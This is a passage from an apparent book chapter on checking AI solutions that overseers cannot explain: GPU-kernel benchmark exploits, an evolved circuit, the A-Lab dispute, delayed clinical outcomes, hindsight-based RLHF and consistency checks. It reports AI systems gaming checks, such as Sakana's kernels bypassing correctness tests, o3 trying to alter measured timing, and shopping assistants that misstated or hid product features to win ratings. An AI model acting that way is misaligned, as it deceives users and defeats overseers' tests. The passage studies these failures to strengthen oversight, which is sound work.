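Exploits in AI-written code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, were harder to see. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote small GPU programs called kernels (unrelated to the kernels in proof assistants), which it said ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outsiders tried to confirm the gains and could not. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user read some of the programs and pointed out a flaw. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then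 acknowledged its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes bypassed the correctness check.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness in KernelBench, a standard test for AI-written GPU programs. KernelBench runs the reference program before the AI's program, so the AI's program may be able to retrieve the correct result the reference program just produced instead of computing it. A program that does this appears both correct and extremely fast, because copying a result takes very little time.

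Sakana's researchers then studied such exploits in more detail in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, but much of it came from flawed tasks, including fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Without those tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some tasks had correct outputs so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If every correct output is close to 0.00001 and the test tolerates errors of 0.01, a program that always returns zero will pass.

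KernelBench also tested each program on inputs of a single size and format. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. Their system still found programs up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard ones, so some of the gains were real. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the original failure as a missing requirement. If a program is said to work for a range of input sizes, it should have to pass on sizes in that range that the visible tests leave out.

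A system can cheat on the measurement of speed as well as on the test of correctness. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes how METR asked o3 to make a GPU program faster, and the model instead tried to alter the time that the scoring program measured. An overseer can often catch this without reading the code by timing the program with a clock that the system cannot reach.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

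Physical experiments avoid some of these problems because there are no simulator bugs to exploit, but a solution can still depend on a peculiarity of the equipment.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. His equipment loaded each candidate onto a real chip, played both tones and measured how well the output separated them. The chip was a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections a user can set, and the search could use a ten-by-ten corner of it. Thompson left out the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of an ordinary digital circuit in step. Within about 5,000 generations, the search produced a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

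To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another. Fixing most cells made no difference. A few had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much, but not all, of the circuit's behaviour.

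The circuit performed worse when Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, and it worked reliably only in roughly the temperature range of the search. It depended on physical properties of the original patch of silicon that no designer would rely on and no digital simulation would have included.

Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what the overseer wanted. The circuit was a genuine solution for someone who needed that chip to distinguish two tones in that room, but an exploit for someone who wanted a design to manufacture, because the test used only one chip. In later experiments, Thompson tested each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, so a circuit could score well only by working on all of them.

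### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023, its builders reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. Computer calculations had predicted that each target compound would be stable. The system proposed a recipe, and robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. In this technique, a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared the pattern with those of known and predicted crystals and estimated how much of the target the sample contained. If the estimate was too low, the system tried another recipe.

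Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues checked the reported products one by one and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated fits between measured and calculated patterns were poor, and some of the compounds were already known.

The most common problem concerned the order of atoms in the crystal. The stability calculations assumed ordered crystals, in which two metals in a compound would each have their own positions. In a disordered crystal, the two metals share the same positions at random. An ordered crystal usually produces extra peaks in its diffraction pattern, but these may be weak, and the two patterns can otherwise look much alike. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already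 knew. The software had checked whether the pattern fitted the predicted crystal, but had not properly tested whether a known one fitted equally well.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could have analysed the samples more carefully, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots did make compounds without human help. The critics dispute the claim about what those compounds were, which is the claim that matters most for a laboratory meant to discover materials.

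Nobody suggested that the A-Lab had cheated. A system can produce a false positive just by trying repeatedly until it passes a check that cannot distinguish between two possibilities.

### Replication under changed conditions

Repeating an experiment exactly guards against luck but not against a quirk of the apparatus, which will produce the same result again. Thompson's circuit would have kept passing tests on its original patch of the chip. To separate a real effect from a quirk, the experimenter has to change something that the quirk depends on and the effect does not.

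Bayes' rule shows the difference between repeating a test identically and repeating it under changed conditions. If a solution has a 60% chance of being an exploit, as in the earlier example of a weak check, and an identical repetition would succeed 99% of the time for genuine solutions and exploits alike, success leaves that chance at 60%. If a genuine solution would succeed 90% of the time under changed conditions and an exploit only 10%, success lowers the chance of an exploit to about 14%.

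| Result of the new experiment | Odds of an exploit | Chance of an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under the same conditions | 1.5 | 60% |
| Succeeds under changed conditions | 1.5 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.17 | 14% |
| Fails under changed conditions | 1.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 13.5 | 93% |

A second success could bring the chance below 2% if it came under a change that would expose a different sort of quirk. If the second change would expose only the same quirk as the first, the second success adds little.

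A check has to change the part of the procedure that might be at fault. Another laboratory could have repeated the A-Lab's recipes in different furnaces and obtained the same powders, but the same software would have made the same mistakes in analysing them. The critics learned more by analysing the original data differently. Another kind of measurement could test the result further, particularly one that distinguishes ordered from disordered crystals more clearly than ordinary X-ray diffraction does.

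GPU programs need to be tested with other kinds of changes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes an incorrect program that KernelBench accepted. The program split a calculation among many parallel processes but did not properly control which of them read the shared results. Such a program may give right answers on one chip, where the processes happen to finish in a convenient order, and wrong answers on another. KernelBench did not vary the hardware, the input shapes or the inputs' memory layout, and changing any of these might have exposed the fault.

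It is harder to choose which test conditions to vary when overseers can't explain a solution. An engineer who understands a circuit knows whether it should be sensitive to temperature, but these overseers don't know what the solution depends on. One option is to vary many conditions at once, including all those in which the solution will be used. If it fails, the overseers can then change the conditions one at a time to find the cause.

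A result can be true and still fail to replicate, because the effect may occur only under narrow conditions. A chemical reaction, for example, may need a particular impurity in its ingredients. If adding the impurity makes the reaction work in other laboratories too, the experimenters have learned what it depends on, even if they still can't say why.

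## Waiting for real-world outcomes

An overseer who doesn't know which conditions to test can sometimes wait to see how a solution performs in real use, such as whether a forecast comes true, patients recover, or a software repair survives months of use. Such a *delayed outcome* shows whether the solution worked even if nobody understands it. It is often what the overseer wanted, so it can be closer to the ground truth than any test suite or simulator.

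The costs are time and sometimes harm, and they vary greatly from task to task.

| Task | Decisive outcome | Typical wait | Can harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting next month's inflation | The published figure | Weeks | Only if someone acts on the forecast |
| Repairing software | Whether it fails in use | Days to years | Yes, to its users |
| Treating a chronic disease | Patients' health and survival | Years | Yes, to the first patients |
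| Preventing a rare disaster | The disaster, if it happens | Decades, or never | Yes, the outcome is the harm |
| Choosing a research direction in a young field | Often none that experts agree on | Perhaps never | Hard to tell |

Waiting works well for forecasts but badly for rare disasters. If an unsafe design has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it still has a 90% chance of running for ten years without one. For some research questions, experts still disagree years later and no event settles the question, so waiting doesn't help.

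### How many outcomes it takes

A single outcome may be due to luck. Suppose an AI system recommends one business decision a month, and a coin toss would be right half the time. The overseer wants to know whether the system does better. A common standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If the system's true success rate is *p*, the number of outcomes required is about

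*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

For a success rate of 55%, the numerator is 1.399. Dividing it by 0.05 and squaring the result gives 783 outcomes, or about 65 years of monthly decisions.

| True success rate | Independent outcomes needed | Time at one decision a month |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | About 19,600 | About 1,600 years |
| 55% | 783 | 65 years |
| 60% | 194 | 16 years |
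| 70% | 47 | 4 years |

Large improvements show up quickly, but small ones can take longer than a career to detect. Making many decisions at once shortens the wait, but by less if their outcomes are correlated. For example, 100 investments that depend on the same market, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two, provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer knows the success rate without the system. Usually someone has to measure that too, and distinguishing 55% from 50% then takes about 1,565 outcomes in each of two groups. The groups must also be alike. If managers follow the system's advice only when they already agree with it, its record will partly reflect their judgment. The standard remedy for such confounding is to choose at random which cases follow the system's advice, so that other differences between the groups tend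 to even out.

Even a long track record covers only the system's past solutions, and an alien solution may be unlike any of them. An overseer can learn more if a single solution produces many outcomes, as a drug does when hundreds of patients take it.

### Checking a mammography system two years later

Medicine has the most developed methods for learning from delayed outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two breast screening groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

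The early results favoured the AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. But finding more cancers is not always better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment.

The trial therefore had a delayed check. Gommers and colleagues counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women if the groups were equal in size. The trial mainly tested whether AI raised this rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the upper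 limit of that interval was below 1.20.

The same confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Confirming a 12% reduction at the usual standard would take about 590,000 women in each group, roughly eleven times as many as the trial had. Interval cancers are so rare that few occur even in a very large trial.

Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced during the follow-up. They may have been dangerous cancers that the AI caught years early, or harmless ones. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this doesn't show which they were, because sensitivity also counts harmless cancers. It would have risen to about 78% even if every additional cancer had been harmless and interval cancers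 had not fallen.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The interval-cancer question took nearly five years to answer, from the first enrolments in April 2021 to the results in January 2026, and the more important question of whether women benefit is still open.

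### Surrogate measures

Doctors often shorten the wait with a *surrogate measure*, which they can observe early and expect to predict what patients care about. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. The usual surrogate is forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. FVC falls as the lungs stiffen, so a drug that slows the decline should help patients live longer and better.

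Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a biological target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a drug against it, rentosertib. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes an early trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. The result is promising but not decisive, because each group had only about 18 patients and treatment lasted at most 12 weeks.

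Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the decisive trial in July. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see the first results in December 2029 and, if all goes well, win approval in September 2030, almost 11 years after it identified the target. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the AI can take a project from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that development then moves at the usual pace.

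Another IPF drug, bexotegrast, shows why doctors wait for the longer trial. After a successful 12-week study, Pliant Therapeutics began a larger one with about 360 patients. Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events* reports that FVC declined less on the drug than on placebo, by 72 millilitres at the lower dose and 46 at the higher, but that by week 24 those advantages had shrunk to 58 and 8. Patients on the drug also had a higher risk of events that included worsening disease, hospital stays for breathing problems and death. Pliant stopped the trial in March 2025 and stopped developing the drug for IPF in June.

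The short study had shown no sign of this. Inácio's *Pliant discontinues Phase 2b/3 trial of IPF treatment bexotegrast* reports rates of IPF-related side effects of 7% on the drug and 10% on the placebo in the earlier study, and about 10% and under 3% in the later one. Part of the later gap came from an unusually low rate in the placebo group, so chance may have exaggerated it. But Pliant's analysis of the full data was also unfavorable to the drug. The average time to disease progression in the later trial was 33 weeks, so a 12-week study would have ended long before most of the harm appeared.

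A surrogate can also mislead when people read it too early. In *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*, the higher dose of a drug for related lung diseases held back the decline in FVC until week 10. By week 26, FVC was declining faster in those patients than in the control group (an estimated 158 millilitres against 64), though the trend across doses was not statistically significant.

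FVC can still be useful. *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* combines two trials, each a year long, in which a drug preserved FVC and also reduced clinical worsening, although the trials did not establish that it saved lives. A surrogate predicts well when the drug affects patients mainly through the thing the surrogate measures. Bexotegrast evidently had another effect that FVC did not measure. The problem is worse for an alien solution, because nobody knows how it works and so nobody can say which side effects the surrogate misses.

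### Ratings given in hindsight

Developers of AI assistants rely on a very fast surrogate, people's satisfaction just after a conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an assistant's responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. But good advice often shows its value only after someone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings therefore reward the wrong thing. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its rating either by helping the person or by making them too optimistic.

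Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows raters a simulated outcome before they give their verdict. It has four steps:

1. The assistant advises a user.
2. The user, real or simulated, decides what to do.
3. A language model simulates what happens as a result.
4. The rater sees the conversation and the outcome, and then judges the advice.

The simulator works without seeing the conversation, so the assistant cannot talk it into predicting a happier result.

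Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead a rater needs to see. Let the user's total benefit be a sum of rewards over time, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A rater who sees the first *N* steps misses the rest. When the rater compares two assistants, the missing part can change the difference between them by at most

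γᴺ⁺¹(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ),

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest possible rewards at one step. If raters tend to prefer the assistant with the larger total, and do so more reliably the larger the difference, their choices get closer and closer to those of someone who could see the whole future.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the possible error is 9 for a rater who sees only the first step and 0.05 for one who sees 50 steps further. If later rewards matter more, so that γ = 0.99, reducing the possible error to 0.05 takes about 760 steps. The bexotegrast trials are a real example, since the harm appeared after the 12 weeks that the first study covered. The theorem addresses only how far ahead the rater sees, and assumes that whatever the rater sees is correct.

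### An experiment with shopping assistants

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. An assistant knew the prices and features of three products. The customer needed a particular feature but could not see which products had it. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

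In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions available had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said the third had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

The assistants were small language models, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. For training, the rater usually learned only whether the purchase had the required feature, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. These are the results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

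| Training | Average rating | True benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect satisfaction, but customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight turned that loss into a gain, though the score of 0.18 was still far below the maximum of 1. The small simulator was less accurate than the large one but gave nearly the same benefit.

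Liang and colleagues then ran the comparison with 200 people, using another small model, Llama-3-8B. Each person chatted with one version of the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
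|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants look equally good if you read only the first row. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done.

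The shop was artificial. Participants chose from a few set questions, the models had written the assistants' answers in advance, and nobody spent their own money. Still, the experiment isolates the effect well, because the two assistants differed only in when the rater gave a verdict.

### What a simulator cannot know

The method worked in the shop because the outcome depended on facts the experimenters had already recorded. The product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution, and the simulator only has to show this to the rater. For an alien solution, usually nobody knows the missing fact. A simulator built on the 12-week bexotegrast data would have had no basis for predicting harm at 33 weeks, so showing its predictions to a thousand raters would not have revealed any.

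Only real outcomes provide new evidence about the world. A simulated outcome comes from what the simulator already contains, plus some randomness. It can still stop raters from being swayed and help them use knowledge that exists somewhere in the system.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do little damage because they don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no reason to distort them. This is convincing when the assistant advises on a fixed set of products. But if an AI system designs the options itself, such as new molecules or business plans, training can favour designs whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. The optimizer's curse then applies to the simulator as it does to any other check.

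### Changing systems and early harm

Real outcomes arrive late, and by then conditions may have changed. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past screening cases. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. In the trial, two radiologists read each mammogram that received that score, so an upgrade changes how people work as well as the software's scores.

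Researchers can partly make up for this by running each new version on old cases whose outcomes they know, as that comparison did. The two versions gave the top score to nearly the same share of interval cancers, 44.5% and 45.0%. But old cases can't show how radiologists would have acted on the new scores. The problem is less serious when the solution stays the same. Rentosertib's molecule won't change, so a trial's result will still apply to it in 2030, even if Insilico has replaced the AI that designed it by then.

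People can also apply a result to cases it didn't cover. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in patients who had survived a heart attack. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the result for those patients but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no data. An overseer who generalises from a bad outcome in this way may reject a genuine solution.

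That trial also raises a harder problem, which is that people may be harmed before anyone learns the answer. Among its 1,498 patients, those on the drugs encainide and flecainide were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo. Medicine deals with this by exposing a few people first and monitoring the results as they come in. Researchers stopped the trial of these two drugs after following patients for an average of ten months, and an independent safety board recommended stopping the bexotegrast trial. Without these trials, doctors could have given harmful drugs to far more people.

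Testing a solution on a small scale first works only if any failure would stay contained. A software company, for example, can send an AI's update to 1% of its users and withdraw it if something breaks. A plan cannot be tested this way if its failure would spread to everyone or could not be undone, so the overseer must judge it before it is carried out.

### Outcomes that only look good

An outcome that arrives on time can still mislead, because somebody has to decide what to record and for whom. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a small trial by Cowley and colleagues of lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats. By the sixth week, only 2 of the 24 patients still being measured on the drug had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the drug was effective, but this comparison left out the patients who had died,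 who made up 9 of the 48 who started on the drug and 1 of the 47 who started on the placebo.

The drug improved the figures partly by changing who was left to measure, which could happen without anyone cheating. Researchers usually guard against this by specifying the outcome in advance, counting everyone who started, and including an outcome that is hard to misread, such as death.

The shopping experiment produced a similar failure in an AI system. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers definitely had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. In hindsight, the customer could see that the dishwasher had adjustable racks but had no way of knowing about the cheaper one. Training had rewarded the assistant for outcomes that satisfied the customer, and concealing an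 alternative did not make the outcome look worse. Liang and colleagues also tried showing raters full information about every product, which reveals such alternatives, but real customers seldom learn about the products they missed.

### Auditing a system or training it

An overseer can use delayed outcomes to audit an AI system or to train it. In an audit, the overseer follows up a random sample of accepted solutions and counts how many worked. The system gains nothing from a good result. Moya and colleagues showed that an overseer needs information from outside the check to detect exploits, and an audit supplies it.

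In training, the measured outcome becomes the reward, which makes it another flawed check that the system can learn to exploit. Suppose a hospital rewards an AI system for having few deaths among the patients it manages. The system could learn to treat them better, or to transfer the sickest to another hospital before they die. A more capable system may have more ways to affect the measurement, including tampering with the sensors that record the outcome. In one experiment with MONA, reward hacking came back when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

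Training on outcomes can still teach a system things that no rater knows, as it did when AlphaGo learned from wins and losses. The shopping experiment also shows that even limited hindsight can be far better than immediate ratings. Training on outcomes works best when the outcome comes quickly, is hard to manipulate and covers most of what the overseer wants. Go meets all three conditions, but medicine usually fails at least the first.

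An overseer who does both should keep some outcomes out of training, like held-out tests in software. If developers use those outcomes to choose between systems, the chosen system's score will tend to overstate its true success rate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. For example, if 20 systems all have a true success rate of 50% and developers audit each on 100 independent outcomes, the best will score about 59% on average. A fresh audit of the winner would remove this bias, but developers would have to wait for new outcomes.

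The audit should also use a different measure of the outcome from the one used in training. Comparing each purchase with the shop's full price list would have exposed the blind spot that the assistant had learned to exploit, while asking more customers whether they were happy with their dishwasher would have repeated it.

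## Consistency checks that need no answer key

An overseer who cannot wait for a real outcome can still compare a system's answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes this as a way to find mistakes when nobody can grade the individual answers. Some sets of answers cannot all be right, even if nobody knows which answer is right. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage.

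A consistency check needs a set of related questions and a rule that the true answers must obey. Suppose a system gives a new alloy a 50% chance of lasting ten years in seawater and, when asked separately, a 70% chance of not lasting that long. The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong by 10 percentage points or more. The overseer can work this out without knowing any metallurgy, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

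Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how bad a contradiction is by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. If the system bought $1 tickets on both outcomes at its own estimates, it would pay $1.20 and get back exactly $1. Their measure uses a market whose prices move as bets come in. For forecasts *a* for an event and *b* for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

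−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)].

This gives 0.043 for the alloy. It gives 0.010 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for 89% and 1%, although both sums miss 100% by ten points. The second pair is worse because it implies both an 11% and a 1% chance of the same event, an elevenfold difference.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. People can see whether it wins, but they can't grade its evaluation of a single position, which runs from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

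| Rule | Positions tested | Evaluations differed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move changes little | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

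Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black no chance, because White could now force checkmate. Leela can be very strong and still blunder, like the superhuman Go programs that lose to cyclic attacks. When Fluri and colleagues searched for positions that would cause large contradictions, they found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

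They then asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events. Each rule had its own violation score, from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often that score exceeded 0.2. For an event and its negation, a score above 0.2 means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
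| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities move only one way, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third test used the criminal records of 1,560 suspects. Fluri and colleagues made ten copies of each record and altered them to be clearly better or clearly worse than the original, for instance by changing the number of earlier crimes. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The rate may be low because each record had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule, which can be consistent even if it is bad law.

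### Newer models

Those language models are now very old, and current ones pass the simplest checks almost every time. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The probabilities a model gave to all possible states of an unknown fact typically added up to within 0.02 of 1.

Potash found more trouble when a model had to reason through the unknown fact. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The probability of closure must equal the average of its probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. The correct figures are

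0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them.

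Potash knew the true probabilities, so he could also test whether inconsistency is a useful warning of error. Within each model, the direct answers with large gaps were between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small gaps. This is partly arithmetic, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But an overseer can calculate the gap without knowing the truth and use it to decide which answers to investigate.

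Less familiar checks still exposed gross failures in models from late 2025. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to evaluate 500 chess positions without pawns, before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations came within the value of three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the pairs. Some models often declared the rotated positions illegal.

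### Consistent and wrong

Contradictory answers prove that a system has made an error, but it can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question. A system can also avoid contradictions by rarely committing to an answer. In *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B had the fewest violations of the models compared, but it seldom committed to one.

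Consistent errors are common in practice. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions with known answers and varied each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. It counted an answer as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every version got the same answer.

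| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | 19,579 | 1,213 | 6% |
| **Inconsistent** | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones, so consistency is informative here. But most answers were consistent, and so were 60% of the wrong ones. An overseer who discarded every inconsistent answer would cut the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. Raising the consistency threshold hardly helps, because in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

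Comparing the two models would also miss many of these errors. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of the items they had in common, whereas independent mistakes would have produced only about 45 shared errors of any kind.

Disagreement between systems, on the other hand, can rule out some assessments of the group's accuracy, as *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) describes. Suppose two systems disagree on 30 of 100 multiple-choice questions. At most one of them is right on each of those 30, so together they have at most 170 right answers out of 200, and they cannot both be more than 85% accurate.

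Many exploits would pass a consistency check. If an AI system designs a bridge using a simulator that overstates the strength of steel, its predictions for light loads, heavy loads and high winds all rest on the same wrong figure, so they agree with one another. The check would help only if the overseer included a question that the system answers from some other source, such as a laboratory test on the steel.

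Training a system to be consistent weakens the evidence further, because the system may learn to satisfy the rules without getting better at the task. Fluri and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, but this did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other kinds of check.

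Correcting forecasts can improve both consistency and accuracy if the correction draws on the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a GPT-5.1 forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise its forecasts. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) fell by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency, but its Brier score was 4% worse than the original, so an overseer who saw only the consistency results would have chosen the less accurate forecasts.

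Overseers can keep some rules out of training, as they do with held-out tests. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having an adversary look for new questions on which the system will contradict itself. Both precautions make it harder to pass the checks by learning particular rules, but neither would expose the bridge designer, whose answers are consistent.

### Specialists who rule answers out

Some tasks need more expertise than any one person has, but a specialist may still be able to reject a wrong answer. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

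Each question has *K* possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and each answer has its own specialist. For each question, the overseer picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is the right one. A "no" rules out one wrong answer. Let *q* be the share of these cases in which the AI did not choose the answer that the specialist ruled out. The estimate of its accuracy is

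*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

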